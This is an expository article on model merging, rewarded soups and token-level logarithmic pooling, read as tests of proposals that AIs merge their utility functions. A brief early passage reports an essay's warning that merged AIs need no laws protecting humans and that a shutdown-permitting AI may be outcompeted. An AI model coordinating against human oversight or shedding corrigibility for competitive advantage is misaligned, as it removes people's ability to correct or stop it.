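# Model merging and reward soups as tests of whether utility functions can be merged

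## Adding utilities, adding rewards and combining networks

Model merging is the combination of two or more trained neural networks into a single system, usually without further training. Engineers use it to save computing time. If training has made one copy of a language model more helpful and another less harmful, merging them may produce a model with both qualities for a small fraction of the computation a new training run needs. Theorists of artificial intelligence had already used "merging" for a different proposal, in which two AI agents with conflicting goals end the conflict by building one successor to serve both. Each agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The successor maximises a weighted sum of the two functions.

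Since 2023 researchers have run experiments that resemble the theorists' proposal. They train copies of one model to score well by different criteria, then combine the trained copies. They can also train another copy on the weighted sum of the criteria and see how close the combined model comes to it. The resemblance has limits because a trained network may not have a utility function, but anyone with enough computing power can run the comparison.

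### The proposal to merge instead of trade

Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to the SL4 mailing list, compares two ways for corporations to cooperate. Corporations that trade bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing opportunities because each knows things the other does not. Those that merge instead bear agency costs, the losses that arise when the people running a firm pursue their own ends. Dai argued that merging might be much better for AIs. They would build a third AI that tries to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The new AI would have no private ends, so there would be no agency costs. Each original AI would need to check the design only once, during construction, which seemed to Dai much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running.

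Dai concluded from this that any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into a single AI. Minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves could reach nearly the same result if each adopted the combined utility function and a trusted third party verified the change. That process might stop when only two blocs remain, because there would be no third party left.

Vladimir Slepnev, who writes online as cousin_it, later split the problem into bargaining, which settles which efficient outcome the parties will aim for, and enforcement, which keeps them from cheating. Slepnev thought that bargaining was hard and that enforcement was fairly easy for AIs, and gave the jointly built successor as the simplest example of enforcement. The successor should be a rational agent whose utility function is a weighted sum of the original two, with a lottery over the weights to handle flat stretches in the range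 of possible trade-offs.

*Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans could not count on such laws to protect them. The essay also warns that an AI built to let humans shut it down or change it may be unable to merge with one that lacks this feature, and may therefore lose out in competition.

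The formal basis for using a weighted sum rather than some other blend is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, gives a short proof of it for groups of agents. The theorem assumes that each member of a group, and the group as a whole, has preferences between lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) consistent enough to act as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. It also assumes that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility function must then equal a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant. If it contained anything else, there would be two lotteries that differed only in that extra part, and the group would prefer one of them even though every member was indifferent. The indifference condition alone permits negative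 weights. As Pivato explains in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, the weights cannot be negative if the group also finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does. They are all positive if the group prefers a lottery whenever at least one member strictly prefers it and no member is opposed.

The theorem leaves the choice of weights open. Here, a preference weight w is the share of importance that one utility function gets in the sum. This share is meaningless until someone fixes the units of each utility function, because multiplying a function by ten makes its influence on the sum ten times larger without changing the choices of the agent it describes.

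*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) also derives a weighted sum, but from a problem closer to engineering, in which two players jointly build a machine and must choose the rule by which it will act. Critch calls a rule Pareto optimal if no other rule is better for both players, and proves that the Pareto-optimal rules are exactly those that maximise some weighted sum of the players' expected utilities. The proof assumes that the machine can draw a random number at the start and use it to choose between rules.

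Both results reduce to adding utility functions only when the parties share the same beliefs. Dai saw this problem within two months, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). In the example, two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. The contents are worth 3 units of utility to each AI, and an attempt costs a dollar that would otherwise bring 2 units. Each AI is 90% sure of its own guess at the combination, but the guesses differ. Acting alone, each AI expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from an attempt, which is more than 2, so it tries. A merged AI with the average of their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 units and leave the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

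Dai had suggested in the first message that beliefs be averaged along with utilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler derive the same rule from a version of Harsanyi's indifference condition adapted to people who disagree about probabilities. But Critch showed that averaging with fixed weights can leave both players worse off than they need to be. To be efficient, a machine has to evaluate each player's prospects using that player's own beliefs, and over time give more priority to the player whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

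### Rewards, policies and the KL penalty

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities. The parameters define the model's policy, which gives each possible output y a probability π(y | x) for an input x.

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. In these experiments, it aims to increase a reward, a number r(x, y) that scores y as an answer to x. Some rewards are formulas, such as a measure of readability. Others come from a separate network trained on human judgements. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) used one such network to reward summaries of news articles for completeness and another to reward them for factual accuracy. Rewards take the place of utilities here. A reward scores the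 text directly, so nothing in the experiments corresponds to the two AIs' rival guesses about the lock. In that case, according to the theory, a plain weighted sum is the right target.

All the copies start from one shared model, the reference model π_ref. A policy that chased reward alone could drift into strange texts that happen to score well, so trainers usually charge it for moving away from the reference model. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, write the goal of fine-tuning as finding the policy π that maximises

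$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's outputs. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

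The logarithm in this sum is the log-ratio of output y, which is the log of the policy's probability for y minus the log of the reference model's. The divergence is the average log-ratio over the policy's own outputs, and it is zero only if the two models assign the same probabilities. The constant β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the reference model it started from, even when moving further away would earn more reward.

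If training worked perfectly and the network could represent any policy, the winner would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Even an ideal fine-tuned policy differs from Dai's successor, which would always take the option with the highest expected score. Fine-tuning multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by a factor that grows with the reward, so lower-scoring outputs keep some probability. The policy approaches the successor's behaviour as β approaches zero. Experimenters who speak of maximising a reward generally mean maximising the reward minus this penalty.

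With several rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the summed reward is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where the preference weights add up to one. A directly trained policy is fine-tuned on the summed reward and serves as the standard of comparison. Parent models are the models that go into a combination, each fine-tuned on a single reward. The warning about units applies here too, since a reward that runs from 0 to 100 will swamp one that runs from 0 to 1 unless they are rescaled. Hamidieh and colleagues put their formula-based rewards on a common scale before adding them.

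The Pareto front is the set of achievable outcomes where no available policy can raise one reward without lowering another. On a plot with one reward on each axis, it is the outer edge of the achievable region. Nobody knows where that edge lies for a real network, because better data or a better training method could always push it outwards. Rame and colleagues therefore treat the front as relative to a training procedure, and compare the fronts that different methods produce when everything else is the same.

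### Three operations called merging

Training on the summed reward is the most literal version of the merger proposal, because it adds the goals before any training and then trains a new policy on the sum. Rame and colleagues note that each choice of preference weights needs its own training run and that a small change in the weights can alter the solution considerably, so covering the range of possible preferences requires training many networks.

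A method that takes less compute leaves the parents unchanged and combines their output probabilities as they generate text. At each token, a formula merges the parents' probabilities into a single set, from which the system draws the next token. The mixing coefficient λ is each parent's share in the formula. The two standard formulas come from research on pooling experts' opinions. Linear pooling averages the probabilities, while logarithmic pooling averages their logarithms and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) treats an agent purely as a probability distribution over outcomes, and derives both formulas by finding the distribution closest to all the individual agents' distributions under two measures of closeness. With either formula, all the parents must run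 whenever the combination is used.

A third operation works on the insides of the networks. Parameter averaging takes each parameter of the first parent and the corresponding parameter of the second, and puts their weighted average into a new network:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{merged}}=\lambda\,\theta_1+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_2.$$

The result is one ordinary network that takes no more compute to run than either parent. If the parents were trained on different rewards, it is called a rewarded soup.

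A toy case shows how much depends on the choice. Let a prompt have three possible replies, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives equal probability. The first reward scores them 1, 0 and 0.7, and the second scores them 0, 1 and 0.7. Set β to 0.2, give the two rewards equal preference weights, and give the two parents equal mixing coefficients. The formula for the ideal policy then yields these probabilities:

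| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent trained on the first reward | 81.3% | 0.5% | 18.1% |
| Parent trained on the second reward | 0.5% | 81.3% | 18.1% |
| Directly trained on the summed reward | 21.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Logarithmic pool of the parents | 21.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Linear pool of the parents | 40.9% | 40.9% | 18.1% |

The logarithmic pool reproduces the directly trained policy, while the linear pool gives a very different one. The table has no row for parameter averaging because the parents' probabilities do not determine its result. Many different parameter settings give the same probabilities for these three replies, and their averages can behave quite differently. A network's outputs are not a linear function of its parameters, so averaging two networks' parameters need not produce behaviour halfway between theirs. When Hamidieh and colleagues fine-tuned 20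 copies of a small language model on 20 different rewards, the changes in the parameters were nearly at right angles to one another, while the changes in the log-ratios varied along far fewer directions.

### Four tests of a merged model

A combined model can behave like a maximiser of the summed reward in some respects but not in others.

The minimum requirement is that no directly trained policy beats the combined model on every reward. In Critch's setting, meeting this requirement against every possible policy would make the model a maximiser of *some* weighted sum, but real comparisons cover only a handful of training runs. Rame and colleagues adopt a stronger form as a working hypothesis, that the averaged networks, taken over all values of λ, trace out the whole Pareto front. The linear pool in the toy case fails even the minimum requirement, since it earns an average of 0.54 on each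 reward while the directly trained policy earns 0.62 on each. The parent trained on the first reward passes easily without any merging, because a policy that puts everything into one reward is hard to beat on that reward. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a model strikes the requested balance.

If two parties agree on a preference weight w of 0.7 for the first reward, setting the mixing coefficient λ to 0.7 isn't guaranteed to give them the best available model. Rame and colleagues prove only that if the averaged networks cover the Pareto front, then for every choice of preference weights some λ gives an optimal network. They don't show which λ that is. They report that in practice one can set λ equal to w, or try several values and keep the one that scores best on held-out examples. This is a minor nuisance for an engineer but a bigger problem for Dai's two AIs, which bargain over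 w before the successor exists. If they have to find the right λ by trial and error, they must also agree on how to run the trials and whose measurements to trust. Even for ideal policies under logarithmic pooling, the best λ differs from w if the two parents had KL penalties of different strength, because the parent with the weaker penalty has moved further for the same reward and so has more influence on the pooled policy.

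A combined model can earn the same rewards as the directly trained policy and still behave differently, since replies with the same scores can differ in tone, length or what they leave out. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore also compare the two models' output distributions. On answers sampled from the directly trained policy, they measure the token-by-token KL divergence from its probabilities to the combined model's, then divide by the same quantity for the reference model. A value of 0 means identical behaviour, and a value of 1 means the combined model is no closer to the directly trained policy than the reference model is. An exact match is not expected, because two training runs on the same reward also differ. They measure that difference by repeating the direct training with another random seed. Of the four tests, this one is the most relevant to side effects, because an agreement to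 maximise a summed reward covers only what the rewards measure, while this test compares the models' full output distributions.

The last test concerns compromise, which reply C in the toy case illustrates. One parent gives A more than four times the probability it gives C, and the other does the same for B. Yet C has the highest summed reward, 0.7 against 0.5 for each of the others, so a maximiser of the sum would choose it. Options like C account for much of what two agents could gain by merging rather than taking turns. Linear pooling of whole replies is in effect taking turns, since a coin flip decides which parent answers. Compromise needs at least three options, because with only two, the one with the higher summed reward must be the favourite of at least one parent. Lee and colleagues prove a related result for agents whose welfare is a logarithmic score. Linear pooling can never make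 every member strictly better off, and no pooling can if there are only two outcomes, but logarithmic pooling sometimes does with three or more.

Average scores are a poor way to detect compromise. A model that gives A-like answers to half its prompts and B-like answers to the rest may still average a decent score on both rewards. To detect this, an experimenter needs prompts for which something like C exists, and has to check which replies the model gives.

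## Which trade-offs a weighted sum can choose

Reply C won in the toy case because it scored 0.7 on both rewards. If it had scored 0.4 on both, a maximiser of the weighted sum would never have picked it, whatever the preference weights. This limit comes from the shape of the Pareto front, not from neural networks, so it would apply to Dai's successor AI as well as to a language model.

### Convex and dented fronts

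On a graph of two rewards, each option is a point (x, y), where x is its first reward and y is its second. Options with the same weighted sum k lie on the line wx + (1 − w)y = k, whose slope depends on the preference weight w. Maximising the sum means moving this line up and to the right, without changing its slope, to the last position where it still touches an available point. Changing w changes the slope, so a different option may then have the highest sum.

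Suppose two rewards have weights w and 1 − w, and three options have the reward scores A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (c, c). Their weighted sums are w, 1 − w and c, so C wins when c is larger than both w and 1 − w. If c is 0.6, C wins for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. If c is 0.4, C never wins, because the larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5.

C is on the Pareto front in both cases, since neither A nor B matches it on both rewards. But when c is 0.4, C lies on the inner side of the straight line from A to B, so the sliding line always passes C while A or B is still ahead. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes the Pareto front from the "convex hull", which contains only the policies that maximise some weighted sum.

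"Concave" has opposite meanings in different papers. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) uses it for the parts of a front that curve inwards, while *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) uses it for a front that bulges outwards. Below, a front is convex if it bulges outwards or runs straight, and dented where it curves inwards.

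Reaching the points inside a dent requires a method other than a weighted sum. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators*, which trains networks to edit other networks, tries Exact Pareto Optimal search. This method looks for the solution that matches a requested balance between objectives and requires no assumption about the front's shape. On a task of reducing bias in a model of census data, it produced a front much like the one from weighted sums, so the limit of weighted sums made little difference in that experiment. The search did need fewer preference settings to cover a large part of the front.

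### Lotteries over models

If C is worth 0.4 to each of two parties, both can do better by tossing a fair coin between A and B, which gives each an expected reward of 0.5. C is therefore no longer on the front once the parties accept lotteries. A biased coin that picks A with probability p gives expected rewards of (p, 1 − p), so varying p traces the whole straight line from A to B. Lotteries also fill in the line between any other two available points, so the front has no dents.

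This is why Critch needed a random draw to prove that every Pareto-optimal rule maximises some weighted sum. *A fungibility theorem*, an essay that credits its theorem to Stuart Armstrong, states the same result for any set of policies that the parties can mix at random. In the proof, the achievable outcomes form a region without dents, and so do the outcomes that would be better for everyone than the chosen one. The two regions do not overlap, so a straight line (or a plane, if there are three rewards) can separate them, and its tilt gives the weights.

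The result also holds for tasks with many steps, such as steering a robot. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that when policies may choose actions at random, the achievable outcomes form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid without dents, and that every point on its front maximises some weighted sum whose weights are all positive. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a simple way to reach the whole front, in which the agent randomly picks one of the deterministic policies that weighted sums select and follows it from start to finish.

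For language models, such a lottery is the linear pooling of whole replies, with one parent drawn at random to answer each prompt. It is a useful baseline for merging, because a merged network does worse than the lottery if its rewards fall below the straight line between its parents' rewards. Rame and colleagues found that their averaged networks were above that line. However, the lottery requires storing both parents, and it balances the rewards only on average.

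Lotteries between two extreme policies reach the whole front only when it is straight. Zhang and colleagues measured how many policies a lottery needs when the front curves outward. For each preference weight, they found the best policy and recorded how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Then they looked for the lottery over a small set of policies that comes closest to matching these frequencies. They call the remaining gap the residual.

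| Task | Policies in the set | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world, rewards that agree | 1 | about 0 |
| Grid world, straight front | 2 | about 0 |
| Grid world, bulging front | 3 | 0.186 |
| Grid world, bulging front | 5 | 0.088 |
| Grid world, bulging front | 9 | 0.024 |
| Grid world, bulging front | 21 | 0.000145 |
| Simulated hopping robot | 3 | 0.443 |
| Simulated hopping robot | 15 | 0.231 |

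The robot's residual was still large with 15 policies, which the experimenters had chosen by searching a pool of candidates for a good set. When they used their own method to train three policies for the robot from scratch, the mean residual was 1.33. Matching behaviour is stricter than matching rewards, though, because two policies can act differently and score the same. In a separate test, the experimenters trained sets of two to five policies on three simulated robots and measured the area under the resulting front. The area was largest with three policies for two of the robots and with five for the other, so adding policies did not always help.

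Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed w, the best single policy in the set scores at least as high as any lottery over the set. This is because a lottery's summed reward is an average of the summed rewards of its policies, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. A maximiser of a weighted sum may therefore be indifferent between a lottery and the best single policy, but it can never strictly prefer the lottery, which is a problem when a lottery is the only bargain the parties would accept.

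### Dividing a dollar

Suppose two parties must divide a dollar and each values money in proportion to the amount. The front is the straight line x + y = 1. With equal weights, every split has the same weighted sum, so the successor has no reason to prefer an even split to giving one party everything. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, it gives the whole dollar to the first party. No weights make it prefer an even split, or a 70–30 one, to all others.

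Slepnev's remedy for this case is a lottery over the weights. The parties bargain over a probability distribution of weights, draw one pair from it and build the successor with that pair. To carry out a 70–30 bargain, they would draw a w above 0.5 with probability 0.7 and a w below 0.5 otherwise. One side still gets the whole dollar, but the first party expects 70 cents and the second 30, and agents that maximise expected utility care only about those expected amounts.

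Dai described the same difficulty in 2008, in a companion to the example of the safe. One AI gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and another gets 1 unit if at least 60% becomes staples. At most one can succeed, and both would fail if they fought a ruinous war or each converted half the universe, so they have good reason to merge.

Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI could merge into one AI, which would have an 81% chance of reaching the paperclip target if it pursued that, or an 80% chance of reaching the staple target if it pursued that instead. With equal weights, the merged AI always pursues paperclips. The staple AI foresees this and refuses to merge. If the weights shift slightly towards staples, the merged AI always pursues staples, and the paperclip AI refuses. At the exact point of balance, the merged AI is indifferent between paperclips,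 staples and any lottery over them. Both original AIs could accept a fair coin toss, which gives them chances of 40.5% and 40%. But under standard decision theory, no agent can value a coin toss between two outcomes above both outcomes. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into an AI that is irrational by the usual definition, and that this definition suits individuals better than groups.

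Slepnev's remedy avoids that conclusion by having the parents toss the coin before the successor exists. Whichever AI results is an ordinary maximiser of expected utility, and both parents accepted the odds. But the loser would want to back out after the toss, so the parents have to bind themselves to the result before they see it. A weaker form of Dai's observation also still holds, because no fixed weighted sum explains why the parents tossed a coin at all.

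In fine-tuned models, the KL penalty smooths this jump from one extreme to the other. Suppose the model chooses only between A and B, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and β is 0.2. The formula for the ideal policy then gives A a probability of 50% when w is 0.5, 73% when w is 0.6 and 88% when w is 0.7. If β is 0.02 instead, A's probability is above 99.9% when w is 0.6. A directly trained policy can therefore look like a negotiated split even when its proportions depend as much on β and the reference model as on w.

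### Nash bargaining and fixed weights

The parties must agree on a distribution before they can draw weights at random from it. The best-known rule for reaching an agreement is the economist John Nash's. The Nash bargaining outcome is the achievable pair of utilities (u₁, u₂) that maximises the product of the parties' gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the utilities they would get without a deal.

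This outcome is always on the front, so it maximizes some weighted sum. The slope of the front at the outcome gives the weights, and calculus shows that each party's weight is proportional to one divided by its gain. Nobody can compute the gains before finding the outcome, so the weights describe a decision the parties have already made. Diffractor's *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* connects this way of deriving weights from a chosen point with Harsanyi's theorem.

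The weights that match Nash's rule also change from one problem to the next. Suppose that on Monday the parties divide a dollar worth 1 unit to each of them, and get nothing if they disagree. Nash's rule gives each of them 0.5, which matches equal weights. On Tuesday they divide something worth 1 unit to the first party but only 0.5 to the second. The rule again splits it evenly, for utilities of 0.5 and 0.25, but the matching weights are now 1/3 and 2/3. A successor that kept Monday's equal weights would give the first party everything on Tuesday.

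A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* took this as an objection to building weighted-sum maximisers at all. The designers would have to find the Nash outcome, derive the weights from the slope, and give them to an AI, which would then work out the answer they already had. They might as well give the AI both utility functions and have it apply Nash's rule directly.

The reply in that discussion was that the parties should bargain once, over a policy for every situation they expect to meet. In the two-day example, separate bargains bring the first party 1 unit in total and the second 0.75. If the second party instead takes all of Monday's dollar and the first takes all of Tuesday's prize, they get 1 unit each, and the first party loses nothing. Any fixed w between 1/3 and 1/2 leads to this plan, and so does Nash's rule if the parties apply it to both days together. *Modeling evidential cooperation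 in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) similarly proves that agents who act separately and cannot communicate reach a Pareto-optimal outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum.

Fixed weights are therefore efficient when the parties can foresee the range of situations they will face and commit to a single plan. Without that foresight, they may end up with weights that neither would have accepted for the situation that arises.

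### The scale of a reward

Equal preference weights give equal treatment only if the rewards share a scale. Multiply the first reward by 10 and leave the weights at one half each:

$$0.5\,(10\,r_1)+0.5\,r_2=5.5\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\,r_1+\tfrac{1}{11}\,r_2\right).$$

In the original units, the equal weights have become 10/11 and 1/11. A compromise C worth 0.6 on both rewards would have won before the change, but now A wins easily. The overall factor of 5.5 doesn't change what a pure maximiser chooses, but in fine-tuning it has the same effect as dividing β by 5.5, so the policy also moves further from the reference model.

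In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show that a plain sum of rewards can improve one at the expense of another. They trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. When they added the two, readability dominated the training because it varied more from one output to the next. One model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The readability formula gave 0.99 to one of its outputs, a simplified English sentence with no Japanese in it.

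The remedy is to standardise each reward before adding it to the others, by subtracting its average over a group of sampled outputs and then dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Multiplying a reward by ten then has no effect, because its standard deviation also grows tenfold. With this change, the same model scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. A separate language model used as a judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for the model trained on the plain sum.

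Standardising rewards is a sensible convention, but it doesn't measure how much each reward matters, because the standard deviation depends on which outputs someone samples. A harmlessness reward might have a standard deviation of 0.1 on cooking questions and 0.5 on prompts designed to provoke a model. Standardising would multiply the reward by 10 in the first case and by 2 in the second, so its influence would differ fivefold even though nobody had changed their mind about how much avoiding harm matters.

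A small spread in scores can also be mostly noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation discards the true size of the differences between answers, which is harmful when scores are noisy and close together. With a reward model trained on human comparisons, dropping the division improved the quality and variety of the answers. *CorrGRPO* (2026) instead proposes leaving the sum of the rewards unchanged and using the correlations between them to set the size of each training step.

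The choice of convention determines what each party to a merger gets. Treutlein argues against choosing a compromise by standardising utility functions and adding them, because the result can leave an agent worse off than no deal. In the dollar example, if the standardised utilities differ even slightly in slope, one party gets nothing, and a party that could have had 20 cents without an agreement will reject the deal. Treutlein prefers Nash's rule, which takes the no-deal outcome into account and does not depend on units. Multiplying one party's utility by ten multiplies every product of gains by ten, so the same outcome still has the highest product.

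## Combining output probabilities during decoding

Once the parties have settled the preference weights and the units, they still need a policy that maximises the summed reward. In the toy case with replies A, B and C, the logarithmic pool of the parents matched the directly trained policy exactly. This match follows from the KL penalty and holds for any rewards and any number of replies. It requires that training has brought each parent to its ideal policy and that the pool works on whole replies, and real language models meet neither condition.

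### Why the product rule is exact

The ideal policy for reward rᵢ multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(rᵢ/β), then divides by a number Zᵢ(x) that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r_i(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z_i(x).$$

So β times a parent's log-ratio equals its reward, apart from a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. Such a constant lifts all responses equally and has no effect on the ideal policy. Now multiply each parent's equation by its preference weight and add them up. The summed reward is β times the weighted sum of the log-ratios, plus another constant. Putting that into the formula for the ideal policy gives

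$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\prod_i\left(\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{w_i}=\;\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}.$$

The reference model cancels in the last step because the preference weights add up to one. The result is the rescaled product of the parents' probabilities, each raised to its preference weight. This is logarithmic pooling with the preference weights as mixing coefficients. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases its method, multi-objective decoding, on this rule.

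In a small example adapted from one of theirs, a prompt has four possible responses. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.25, β is 1, and the two rewards have equal preference weights.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second reward | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Summed reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Parent trained on the first reward | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
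| Parent trained on the second reward | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Directly trained policy | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Product of the parents | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Lottery between the parents | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Both parents give response 4, the compromise, a probability of 0.287, so the square root of the product is also 0.287. They give response 1 probabilities of 0.474 and 0.064, and the square root of that product is only 0.174. Responses 2 and 3 also come to 0.174. The four numbers add up to 0.81, and dividing by that total raises response 4 to 0.35, the same probability that direct training would give it. A lottery that picks one parent at random leaves response 4 at 0.29. The total of 0.81 measures how similar the parents' distributions are. It would be 1 if they were identical, and it shrinks as they diverge.

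The rule also covers parents trained with penalties of different strengths. If parent i had a penalty of strength βᵢ and the target policy has one of strength β, the parent's exponent is wᵢβᵢ/β. If these exponents don't add up to one, the reference model reappears in the formula with an exponent of one minus their sum. Hamidieh and colleagues use this general form. In the example, changing the exponents from 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 and 1 has the same effect as halving β, and raises response 4's share from 0.35 to 0.48.

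### Penalties that keep the rewards readable

Without the penalty, the parent trained on the first reward assigns all its probability to response 1, and the parent trained on the second assigns all of its probability to response 2, so responses 3 and 4 have probability zero under both. Swapping the rewards of responses 3 and 4 would change neither parent, but it would move the best compromise from response 4 to response 3. A rule that depends only on the parents gives the same answer before and after the swap, so it must be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

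Shi and colleagues work out which penalties prevent this. They consider a family of penalties that compare the trained policy with the reference model through the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The function f is convex and equals zero when the ratio is one. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the usual KL penalty. For a response that keeps some probability, the reward equals β times the slope of f at that response's ratio, plus a constant. For the KL penalty, the slope is log u + 1, which falls without limit as the ratio approaches zero. Each further equal cut in a response's probability therefore adds more penalty than the last, and the ideal policy never cuts it to zero. Shi and colleagues call f a barrier function when its slope falls without limit in this way. If f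 is also smooth and strongly convex, each policy corresponds to exactly one set of rewards, up to the constant, and the parents' probabilities are enough to recover the summed reward.

The KL penalty, the same penalty with the two models swapped, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the α-divergences are all barriers, but total variation and the chi-squared divergence are not. With the chi-squared penalty, f(u) = (u − 1)² and the slope at zero is a finite −2, so a response with a low enough reward gets a probability of exactly zero. In the four-response example, every response keeps some probability when β is 1, so this does no harm. When β is 0.02, each parent puts all its probability on its own highest-scoring response, as it would with no penalty. A KL penalty of the same strength leaves the compromise a probability of about one in 70 billion under each parent, and in exact arithmetic the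 product of the two still puts nearly all its probability on the compromise.

Shi and colleagues prove a general version of the failure. If f is not a barrier, then for every method of combining the models there are rewards for which it falls short of another policy by an arbitrarily large amount. The result covers any method whose only inputs are the parents, the reference model and the preference weights, including parameter averaging. The proof needs at least four responses. Two are the parents' favourites, and the compromise response is whichever of the others the method treats worst. This is a worst-case result, so a method may still do well on the rewards people actually use.

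The product is the right combination only for the usual KL penalty. If the penalty takes the KL divergence in the opposite direction, the combined policy's inverse ratio, π_ref/π, equals the weighted average of the parents' inverse ratios, plus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Anyone who combines two models therefore has to know which penalty their developers used.

Dai's two AIs resemble parents trained without a penalty. If an AI always takes its best option, its choices in one situation show which option it ranks first but not how it ranks the others. A successor built from a record of those choices could therefore miss the best compromise. To avoid this, the AIs would have to hand over their utility functions or show what they choose from many different sets of options and lotteries.

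### One token at a time

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a reply of only 20 tokens has about 10⁹⁰ possible versions. Nobody can add up the product over all of them to find the constant that rescales it. Multi-objective decoding therefore applies the rule to the next token only:

1. Run every parent on the prompt and the text so far.
2. For each possible next token, multiply each parent's log-probability by that parent's preference weight and add the results.
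3. Append the token with the highest total.
4. Repeat until the chosen token marks the end of the reply, or the reply reaches its maximum length.

The parents must use the same set of tokens, but they can differ in size and architecture. Every parent has to stay in memory, so Shi and colleagues store some of them as small sets of adjustments to one shared network.

The method picks the top token at each step instead of sampling one, so it produces a single response rather than a distribution. Shi and colleagues justify this by proving that, among responses whose summed reward reaches a certain threshold, the one with the largest product has the highest probability under the reference model. Finding the largest product does not require the unknown constant. But the proof applies to whole responses, and picking the top token at each step may not produce the response with the largest product.

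The product rule can miss the compromise response. Suppose responses 1 and 2 in the example begin with "Yes", and responses 3 and 4 with "Perhaps". Both parents give "Yes" a probability of 0.54 (the sum of two values that round to 0.47 and 0.06). The product rule therefore chooses "Yes", which rules out the compromise and leads to response 1 or 2, each with a summed reward of zero. Keeping the two best openings instead of one would have found the compromise. The published algorithm allows this, but Shi and colleagues kept only one in their summarisation, assistant and safety experiments.

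Drawing tokens at random does not solve the problem. Both parents give "Perhaps" a probability of 0.46, and after "Perhaps" both give response 4 a probability of 0.62, so response 4, the compromise, ends up at 0.29. The other three responses also have the same probabilities as in the lottery, so all the benefit of the product is lost.

The loss comes from the rescaling. Let h_t stand for the prompt and the text before token t, and let Z_t(h_t) be the total of the parents' products over all possible next tokens. The token-by-token policy divides by this total at every step. Hamidieh and colleagues give the exact relation between the two policies:

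$$\pi_{\text{whole}}(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{token}}(y\mid x)\;\frac{\prod_t Z_t(h_t)}{Z(x)}.$$

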